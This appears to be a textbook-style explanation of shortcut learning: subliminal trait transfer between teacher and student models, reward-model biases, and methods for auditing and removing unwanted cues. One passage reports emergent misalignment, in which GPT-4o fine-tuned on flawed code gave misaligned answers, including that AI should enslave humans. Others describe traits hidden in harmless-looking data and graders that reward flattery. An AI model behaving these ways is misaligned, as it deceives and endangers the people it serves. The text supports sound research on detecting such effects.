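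Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times with three extra outputs. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy on real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing, and ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%. This happened because all the outputs share the same hidden layers. Learning digits changed those layers in the teacher, which altered its extra outputs. By learning to match those outputs, the student rebuilt part of the change in its own hidden layers. Its digit outputs could use that change because they had the same starting weights as the teacher's. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, show that the number of extra outputs limits how much can pass from teacher to student.

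Kitkana and Arora also tested whether the theorem's reasoning holds over many steps. At each step, they compared the direction that would match the extra outputs with the direction that would improve digit classification. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but were slightly aligned on 78% of steps. Removing the shared component from each step reduced accuracy to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The slight alignment, repeated throughout training, therefore produced nearly all of the effect.

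### The dispute over LoRA

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Todd Nief and colleagues at the University of Chicago, argues that the effect in language models depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. A layer's weights form a large table $W_0$, and LoRA replaces it with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

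where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. If $W_0$ is 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

Nief and colleagues trained students at many ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened at ranks further from the peak and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation. Before training, the Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default prompt, it named them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with an empty one. Switching off the LoRA correction at just the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of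 the effect for cats and eagles.

Five months later, Feng and colleagues found a problem with the comparison across ranks: Nief's group had used one learning rate throughout, but low ranks need a larger one. Once Feng's group tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new examples.

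Other results also suggest that LoRA is not necessary. Morgulis and Hewitt used a steering vector to give the teacher its trait and found transfer under full fine-tuning in several models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned "cat" students still generated cats more often than the original model.

The claim in Nief's title therefore seems to be wrong, although LoRA does make the effect much easier to produce. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because a hidden preference is a simple change to the model, and a student with little freedom, or with too many examples to memorise, fits the data with simple changes. Penalties on large weights also strengthened the transfer, as this account predicts. But for each setting, Feng's group reported results at the learning rate that gave the most transfer among those that left the student coherent. The results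 therefore show what can happen, but are weaker evidence of how often it would happen to a team that chose its learning rate for other reasons.

The finding about prompts still holds because Feng's group trained and tested with the same default prompt. A team that tests a student under one system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which doesn't assume LoRA, and the digit classifier learned without it. A student can move slightly towards its teacher without its favourite animal changing, so weak or absent transfer under full fine-tuning is compatible with the proof. But the dispute does limit what the theorem can explain. The theorem gives a reason to expect some movement towards the teacher, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular student will change noticeably.

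Training data can also contain a trace of the teacher that the student does not learn. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a prompt under which the training data become more likely. The method approximately recovered the teacher's instruction even from datasets that had not changed their students' preferences. A student's failure to pick up a trait therefore does not prove that the data are clean, and the same data might affect a student trained with other settings.

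### Where the trace is

Most of a number sequence would be the same whichever animal the teacher model preferred. Simon Schrodi and colleagues looked for the exceptions, which they call divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would choose different continuations. Morgulis and Hewitt explain that several continuations are about equally plausible at these points, so a small bias can determine which one is chosen. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that the trait still transferred when Schrodi's group trained students on these tokens alone, and that transfer weakened when they left the tokens out.

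The trace extends beyond the first token where a teacher departs from the original model. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes an experiment that excluded only that token from each example, removing between 5% and 6% of all tokens. This cut the measured transfer from 2.0 to 1.1 with 10,000 examples, but only from 8.5 to 7.1 with 60,000. Deleting the most suspicious tokens would therefore be a weak defence for a large dataset.

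A model's love of owls might make it favour some numbers over others because owls and those numbers are linked in meaning. A cat-loving model, for example, might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Or the link might be an accident of the model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tried to separate these explanations by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should obscure meaningful links but create more accidental ones. Transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama.

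Accidental links would explain why the trait rarely reaches a student with different starting weights, since that student would have different links. They would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. But the noise experiment is indirect evidence for them, because noise might make a model easier to change by any kind of fine-tuning, which would increase transfer whatever the link was. Hadley and Gultepe conclude only that noise plays a key role. They also found that students of steered teachers had internal changes resembling the steering vector, while students of prompted teachers did not. This counts somewhat against the proposal that an instruction works like a steering vector.

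### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

Fine-tuning can teach more than intended even when the flaws in the examples are visible, unlike in subliminal learning, where the data look harmless. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley's group calls this spread of misaligned behaviour to unrelated tasks emergent misalignment.

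The controls help to explain it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the request presented it as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough. One reading is that the examples are evidence about who is answering. A helpful assistant rarely puts a security hole in a user's program without mentioning it, and a malicious one might. A model can fit the examples by learning "write insecure code" or by learning "act maliciously", and the training loss doesn't distinguish between them, just as it didn't distinguish between the shape and the position of Geirhos's stars and moons. If the user asks for insecure code in order to teach a class, a helpful assistant would supply it, and the examples no longer suggest malice. (Inoculation prompting, a method for confining unwanted traits, relies on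 this sensitivity to framing.)

This interpretation fits the controls, but it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads. The questions were selected, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

A setting that limits one of these effects may strengthen the other. Feng and colleagues cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who kept harmful behaviour within its narrow domain by penalising the model for departing from the original model's outputs. In Feng and colleagues' own experiments, similar penalties increased the transfer of hidden preferences.

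### Graders that learn the wrong preferences

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People can't grade millions of answers, so developers first train a reward model on a smaller set of human comparisons. It gives each answer a score $s$, and typically treats the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

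so the difference in scores is the log-odds of the preference. The language model then trains to get high scores. Any unintended pattern in the reward model becomes part of the language model's objective.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five such patterns: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each pattern, a language model wrote two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, and the versions differed mainly in that one property. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair. The reward models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five properties, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

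A strong preference isn't always a fault. The judges and the reward models both liked lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed most on jargon and vagueness, in more than 50% of pairs.

The training data contained a milder version of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers had a list, labellers chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Labellers may have preferred lists partly because more careful answers tended to have them. But when two answers are otherwise equal, a grader that has correctly learned the 65.5% preference will always score the one with a list higher. As in the two-hospital example, the best prediction turns a tendency in the data into a fixed choice. Training a language model against those scores therefore rewards it for using lists everywhere.

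Developers have known about the preference for length for years, and some have selected training data to counter it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using correct answers of about 171 words and padded versions of about 477. An older model scored the padded answers higher. Several newer ones penalised them so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. On questions the models otherwise got right, they favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

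These preferences can interact once a language model trains on the scores. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of these reward models and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither side effect occurred when they trained it without the penalty. With the penalty, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a team that checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the fix had worked.

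## How to find out which cues a trained model uses

Before a team can remove an unwanted cue, it must find out which cues its model uses. It can't learn this from accuracy on held-out data from the same hospitals. An audit usually starts with quick checks of the records and moves on to experiments on the model. Every test can raise a false alarm or miss a cue, so the team needs to know how each one can fail.

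### Candidates from the records

Most datasets come with information about each example, such as the site, device, date, annotator and file format. Any of these could be a cue if it predicts the label and the model can recover it from the input. The team can check both conditions. To check the second, they can train a small network to predict the site or device from the scan.

A model that uses only the records also provides a baseline. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) predicted five conditions in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, from the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. The AUC ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. An image network that scores 0.77 for enlarged hearts may therefore be using only cues to age, sex and beam direction, and nothing about the heart itself.

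Text often has few useful records, so someone has to propose candidate cues. The *UNMASK* method uses a language model for this, which reads training examples without their labels and writes each candidate as a short test that a computer can run. The method keeps a candidate only if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in another. One example comes from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model judges whether the first sentence supports or contradicts the second. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. This pattern is in the data, and a given model may or may not use it.

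### Impossible targets

Some cues aren't recorded anywhere. To look for them, a team can train a network to predict something that the scans shouldn't reveal, such as which clerk registered the patient. If the network succeeds, the scans contain traces of how the hospital works. The network that "predicted" beer drinking from knee X-rays is an example.

In a less extreme case, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026, *ICON decomposition*) trained a network to identify binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older adults. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of this apparent signal came from sex, although an effect of heavy drinking on the brain would also have been a plausible explanation. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex was unrelated to binge drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%.

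This test shows what the inputs contain. A network trained to diagnose pneumonia might ignore every cue that gives away the clerk.

### Masking the relevant part

Masking is closer to the real task. The team hides the part of the input that should matter and tries to predict the usual label from the rest. Sourget's group covered the lungs in PadChest scans with a black rectangle and trained networks on the rest of each image. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. Networks trained on complete scans also did better on scans without lungs than on scans that showed only the lungs.

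A network may score well without the lungs and still not be using a shortcut. Fluid can show at the edge of the lungs, and a mask that follows their outline reveals their shape, so the researchers also used rectangular masks. They asked a radiology resident to read some of the masked scans. He found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible, so the networks were probably using something that doctors would not. The poor scores on lungs alone are weaker evidence, because a network trained on complete scans was not trained on lungs cut out against a black background.

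The same researchers ran the test on photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. Networks trained on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, while those trained without it had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle covered the disc. Judged by performance, the networks this time appeared to be using the right part of the image.

However, a network can use the right part of an image but rely on the wrong feature of it. Doctors compare the size of the disc with that of the cup inside it, and disc size alone doesn't indicate glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the cut-out region in one class of images but not the other, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0, so the network was responding to size. This matters for patients because disc size varies between populations. The experiment doesn't prove that networks trained on whole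 photographs do the same, because a cut-out makes disc size unusually obvious.

Masking tests are also common for text, and researchers have found that they can either overstate or understate a model's reliance on a cue. In language inference, the task MNLI tests, a model that sees only the second sentence often does well. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that models given both sentences got most answers right on examples chosen so that the second sentence alone would mislead. A high score on partial input therefore shows only that a model could ignore the rest of the input.

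A low score on a partial-input test can also mislead, because a dataset may contain trivial patterns that appear only when both parts of the input are present. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets with such patterns, much like XOR, where neither input alone predicts the answer. They also found such patterns in a real dataset. By adding simple patterns from the first sentence, they solved 15% of the examples that the one-sentence test had classed as hard.

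### Removing the image altogether

For models that answer questions about images, the simplest way to mask the input is to leave out the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading models of late 2025 kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. This ratio exaggerates the problem because guessing also earns points. On one set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 was right 43.9% of the time without images and 65.5% with them. Without images, it therefore kept about half of its advantage over the 20% expected from guessing.

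A small language model that cannot process images produced an even more extreme result. After training on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, it outscored all the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The wording of a test without images affects the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A team that tells the model the image is missing will therefore underestimate how well it can do without one. The researchers also discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image, which removed about three quarters of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's score on microscopy questions then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than guessing, so the filter had probably kept questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer.

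Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training allows this. Let $A$ be the answer, $V$ the image and $Q$ the question. The best model that ignores the image has a higher expected log-loss than the best model overall by exactly

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the wording of a yes-or-no question already makes one answer 90% likely, the image can add at most 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. Training therefore does little to make the model use the image.

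Ahmed and colleagues tested models with blank images and with real images of the wrong thing. Depending on the model, 45% to 88% of responses treated the image as if it were the right one. The wrong images make it harder for a model to pass the test just by noticing that a picture is missing.

### Worst-group accuracy

The next step is to compute worst-group accuracy, which is 0% for the hospital rule despite its 90% average. This reveals the problem only if the team divides the test set by the right cue. If the patient's sex were unrelated to the hospital and the diagnosis, dividing the scans from A and B by sex would show about 90% accuracy in every group.

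Small groups produce false alarms. If a model's true accuracy is 85% in each of 50 groups, and each group has 20 test scans, the worst group will typically score about 65% by chance. As with any search through many comparisons, the team should retest the worst group on fresh examples.

Even a real accuracy gap between groups doesn't identify the cue that causes it. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested a network on the Waterbirds dataset and found that it classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. Many of the failures they examined involved size, although researchers usually blame the background when a network mistakes these birds for water birds. About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" in the dataset are water birds, and the network misjudged the size of some land birds. A team that saw only the low score for land birds on water might have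 removed the background and left the size cue in place.

### Testing on a changed source

If a model uses a suspected cue, its accuracy should fall when the cue stops predicting the label. The cleanest test changes only that relationship. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in a training set. A network trained on them had an AUC of 0.92 on new pictures with the same proportions of watermarks, but 0.79 on pictures where half of each class had the watermark. A network trained on pictures with the balanced proportions scored 0.89 on both test sets, so the first network must have been using the watermark.

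Testing on data from another hospital rarely isolates one cue like this. Sourget's group tested their PadChest networks on scans from the NIH. The networks trained on complete scans fell to an AUC of 0.62 for pneumonia and 0.72 for fluid around the lungs. Networks trained on the lungs alone did worse, at 0.55 and 0.53, which suggests that cues outside the lungs weren't the only problem. The patients, equipment and labelling all differed, and the test can't separate these causes.

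A poorly chosen new source can also hide a shortcut. In the running example, the hospital rule failed at the third hospital because that hospital used A's scanner. If it had used B's, the rule would have predicted "no pneumonia" for everyone and been right 90% of the time. The team needs a source where the cue often predicts the wrong label, so it has to choose the source with a suspected cue in mind.

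### Editing one cue

When no such source exists, the team can make the change itself. It edits one cue in each input $x_i$ to produce $x_i'$, keeps everything else the same, and measures the average change in the model's output $f$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i') - f(x_i)\right]$$

Suppose the team replaces B's scanner mark with A's. The lung rule's answers won't change, and the hospital rule's will all switch to pneumonia. The best predictor that uses both cues will raise its probability of pneumonia from 2% to 61% for patients with clear lungs, and from 39% to 98% for patients with cloudy lungs. Editing a cue therefore measures how much a model relies on it, even when the model also uses the right evidence.

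Diseases are hard to copy, although a scanner mark might be easy. Two radiologists therefore checked the chest X-rays to which the image generator in *RoentMod* had added diseases, and judged 745 of 800 (about 93%) realistic. For six of the eight diseases tried, the requested finding appeared in 89–99% of the edits. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared in 76% and 70%, so *RoentMod* left them out of the tests on existing models.

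Adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other diseases by different amounts in the four models tested. In Ark+, the scores rose by 20 to 58 percentile points, meaning the edited scan ranked that much higher among all scans. In ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points.

Some of those increases may have been correct. The generator learned from real scans, in which diseases occur together, and it sometimes adds more than the user requests. For most of the diseases, the radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the edits, so a model that reports one may be right. Unrelated findings rarely appeared, so if adding fluid in the lungs raises the prediction for a hernia, that is better evidence of a shortcut. The generator might also leave traces too faint for radiologists to see, and networks can respond to such traces. A useful control would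 be to run the editor without adding a disease and check whether the predictions change.

Editing text can help show which of the cues that correlate with a label a model actually uses. For each of ten cues in MNLI, *UNMASK* had one language model rewrite sentences to remove the cue and a second check that the meaning had survived. In BERT, an older language model, removing the cue lowered the predicted probability of the associated label for nine of the ten cues. In RoBERTa, a similar model, it did so for only six. Some words associated with contradiction raised the probability of that label in BERT but not in RoBERTa. In models that judge whether reviews are positive, none of the suspected cues passed the test. When several cues occurred in the same sentence, the rewriting removed them together, so part of the effect credited to one cue may belong to another.

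### What a model encodes and what it uses

Researchers can also look inside the network, usually with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the hospital, from the activations in one layer. If the probe succeeds, the hospital can be decoded from that layer, but the model may not use that information.

The two-hospital example shows why. The lung rule never uses the scanner mark. It labels 3,900 of hospital A's 5,000 scans cloudy, but only 1,100 of B's, because A has more ill patients. A probe given only the rule's verdict could therefore identify the right hospital for 78% of patients by predicting "A" for cloudy and "B" for clear, even though the rule ignores the hospital. Among ill patients, however, the rule labels 85% of scans cloudy at both hospitals, so the verdict gives no further information about the hospital once the diagnosis is known.

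Rane and colleagues built a method, ICON, around this kind of adjustment. The user supplies a list of concepts and the label. ICON finds the combination of these that varies most closely with the layer's activations, subtracts it, and repeats the search on what remains. It then reports how much of the layer's variation each concept explains and how much remains unexplained. When two concepts could explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the one with the stronger link.

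The researchers tested ICON on a skin-cancer network trained without any images that had a microscope-lens border. They made the border increasingly common in the test images of melanomas. A linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the border, while ICON attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers. In networks trained to use the border, ICON's figure for the final output rose to 43%. Both kinds of network encoded the border in their early layers, but only those trained to use it still encoded it near the output.

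On a network that estimates age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status, sex and household income highly. A statistical test found no significant link between any of these and the predictions after accounting for age and the other concepts, and ICON gave all three almost no weight. ICON also showed that the supplied list failed to explain about 22% of the variation in the output, so the list may be missing something. But ICON's lists are short partly because of how it divides credit. If a model uses two closely related cues, ICON may give the weaker one almost no weight. ICON also measures only linear relationships, and its results are correlations that need a follow-up experiment.

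Failing to decode a cue doesn't prove it is absent either. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 detection methods to chest X-ray representations. Linear probes found the patient's sex but missed race, which several other methods flagged. Race may be encoded in a more complicated way than linear probes can detect. But three of the 13 methods also gave false positives on every synthetic dataset with no demographic signal. Of the other ten, three or four flagged race in one hospital's data and two did in another's, which is modest evidence that the representations encode race.

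The best way to test whether a model uses a cue would be to change the internal signal that carries it and see whether the predictions change. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks only partly separate spurious features from the rest, to a degree that depends on the architecture. Switching off the neurons that carry an unwanted cue may therefore also disrupt cues the model should use.

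### Why heatmaps are weak evidence

Many audits use attribution maps, which are heatmaps that score each pixel by its contribution to a prediction. In 2019, one such method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark did predict the class. Clark's group used their cat and dog pictures to test whether these maps reveal what a network has learned. They trained some networks with a watermark mostly on dogs, some with it equally common in both classes, and some without it.

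All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance per pixel. Its presence explained 45–67% of the variation in importance. Some networks were trained with the watermark mostly on dogs, and others with it equally often on each class. In a comparison of the two, whether the watermark had predicted the class during training explained at most 3% of the variation. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow visual salience.

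The maps gave watermarks the most importance for the networks trained without them. This may not be an error, because watermarks slightly reduced those networks' accuracy, which suggests that an unfamiliar object was affecting their output. The balanced networks are the better comparison because the watermark barely affected their accuracy, and the maps still highlighted it. The study used one type of network and the methods' default settings, so other combinations may do better.

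A highlighted scanner mark is therefore a reason to edit the mark and measure the effect. To interpret the map itself, the team would need to train a second network on data where the mark has no predictive value, and its map would have to differ from the first. Maps can also be falsely reassuring. In the glaucoma study, a map correctly highlighted the optic disc but couldn't show whether the network was using the disc's size or the cup inside it. Faint scanner noise spread over the whole image may not stand out on a map.

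### Searching for groups nobody has named

Every test so far, except the impossible-target and masking tests, requires you to already suspect a particular cue. Those two can show that something is wrong without identifying it. Slice discovery methods try to find candidate cues automatically. Most look for clusters of similar examples on which the model does badly, and some then describe the clusters in words.

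Konforti and colleagues measured how well these methods work on Waterbirds, where researchers already know the failing groups. For each group, they took the discovered cluster that matched it best and counted how many of the cluster's ten most typical images belonged to the group. With an ordinary network, the share was 53% for a method called Domino, 34% for GEORGE, 25% for HiBug2 and 5% for Spotlight. Only about 5% of all the images in Domino's matching clusters belonged to the groups they were matched with. These scores are also inflated, because the researchers used the known groups to pick the best cluster, which a real auditor couldn't do.

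Their own method, which scored 78–83%, requires a network that first predicts a set of concepts chosen by people and then uses these to predict the class. The background was one of the concepts, so the method could pick the right answer from an existing list. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks mostly use simplified correlations like the one in Waterbirds, and real failures may be harder to find.

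Other methods need less information. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a network's activations into recurring concepts and ranks them as possible shortcuts without using group labels. *UNBOX* (2026) uses only the model's output probabilities. It generates images that the model confidently assigns to a class and has another model describe them. On Waterbirds, this produced "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. Someone still has to decide which of the described features are unwanted cues.

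People often misread the results as well. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) showed users discovered clusters and asked them where the model fails. Users drew different conclusions from the same cluster, and when a description fitted most of a cluster's images, the model didn't necessarily fail on every image that matched it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends testing the model on every example that fits the description.

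Methods that search for a model's errors also need test data on which the model makes some. Among 1,000 held-out scans from A and B, the hospital rule makes about 100 mistakes, all on healthy patients at A or ill patients at B, so a good method could find the pattern. If every patient at A were ill and every patient at B healthy, the rule would make no mistakes, and these methods would have nothing to find. The shortcut would then stay hidden until someone tested the scanner mark or used the model at a hospital where the mark did not match the diagnosis.

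## Changing the data or the training objective to remove an unwanted cue

If an audit shows that the pneumonia classifier relies on the scanner mark, the team can change the training data or the loss so that using the mark no longer helps. Erasing the mark from the images probably won't be enough, because most regions of a scan can reveal the hospital.

The main argument for removing a cue during training is that nobody has to deal with it later. Staff at a new hospital don't need to know which scanners the training data came from, or notice when the mark is misleading. The team needs a hospital label for each scan only while it trains the model. The model uses the mark because it lowers the average loss on these data, and removal addresses that cause. The methods below are ordered roughly by how much information they need about the cue, from most to least.

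### Collecting scans from more hospitals

The team could add 5,000 scans from the third hospital, which uses A's scanner and where 10% of patients have pneumonia. Half of the 10,000 scans with A's mark would then show pneumonia, so the best predictor would rely on the lungs for those scans. But only 10% of the scans with B's mark show pneumonia, and the best predictor would still call all of them healthy. To change that, the team would need scans from a hospital that uses B's scanner and has mostly ill patients. Adding scans from ten more hospitals like A and B would not weaken the shortcut.

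Zech's experiment suggests that breaking the link between hospital and pneumonia works on real data, since the network did better on scans from Indiana when both training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate.

New data are expensive, and each new hospital may add its own cues. The team should also record where every scan came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that researchers routinely shuffle examples from different sources together, destroying information about which correlations are stable.

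### Giving each group equal weight

If the team can't find suitable hospitals, it can reweight the scans it has. To give each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight, it counts each of the 1,000 scans in the two small groups nine times as heavily as the others. Among both ill and healthy patients, half of the weight now belongs to hospital A, so the contribution of A's mark to the log-odds changes from $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to

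$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid \text{ill})}{P(A\mid \text{healthy})} = \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0$$

Cloudy lungs still add 1.73, because reweighting doesn't change how the lungs look within a group. The best predictor therefore uses only the lungs. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 85%, and average accuracy on the original mix of patients falls from 90% to 85%.

At these two hospitals, the best possible accuracy is 90% with both cues and 85% without the hospital cue, so any method that fully removes the hospital cue will make at least 500 more mistakes on the 10,000 scans than the best model that uses both. But at the third hospital, the model will be right 85% of the time instead of 10%. If the intended cue predicts the label perfectly, as hair does for hair colour, removing the shortcut need not reduce accuracy.

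Reweighting also changes what the model's probabilities mean, since it trains as though half of all patients were ill. At a hospital where 10% are ill, a patient with cloudy lungs has a 39% chance of pneumonia, while the model would report 85%. The team can correct this by subtracting 2.20 from the log-odds. (Every patient there would then have a probability below 50%, so the hospital would need a lower cutoff for further tests.)

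Unequal weights make the data less informative. The 10,000 weighted scans are as informative as about 3,600 equally weighted ones for estimating an average. The team could instead discard scans until every group has 500, but that would leave only 2,000.

Even so, discarding data can work better for large networks. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which shrinking the large groups gave lower worst-group error than upweighting the small ones, and other work in which worst-group accuracy under upweighting fell late in training. One likely reason is that a network can follow the mark and memorise the 1,000 exceptions. Once their loss is nearly zero, multiplying it by nine has little effect. After the team shrinks the large groups, the mark is right for only half of the remaining scans, so following it helps the network much less.

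### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Equal weights suit the two hospitals because all four groups are equally hard. In other datasets, one group may need more weight than the rest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

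$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $P_g$ for the distribution of examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, and uses these weights when it updates the network. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

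They compared it with ordinary training and with equal group weights on Waterbirds, on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the unwanted cue was negation. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
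| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On MNLI, weighting the groups equally led to lower worst-group and average accuracy than ordinary training, apparently because it put too much emphasis on the rarest group.

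These results depend on preventing the network from fitting the training set perfectly. When the loss is near zero on every training example, it is also near zero on the worst group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. On CelebA, with standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised this to 86.7% for group DRO, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached 37.8%.

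Small groups also overfit more. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points lower than training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. It also protects only the groups that someone has defined.

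### Looking for what stays the same across sources

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs to know which source each example came from, but nobody has to name the unwanted cue. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal at every source. In practice, they minimise

$$\sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

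where $R^e$ is the average loss at source $e$, $\Phi$ is the network's output and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $w$ multiplies the output and stays fixed at 1. If making the output slightly stronger or weaker would lower the loss at one source, the gradient there isn't zero and the network pays a penalty. A cue that is right 90% of the time at one source and 80% at another should count for more at the first, so a network that uses it can't avoid the penalty at both.

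"Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) tested its method on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey images, which could not use colour, got 73.0% in the test.

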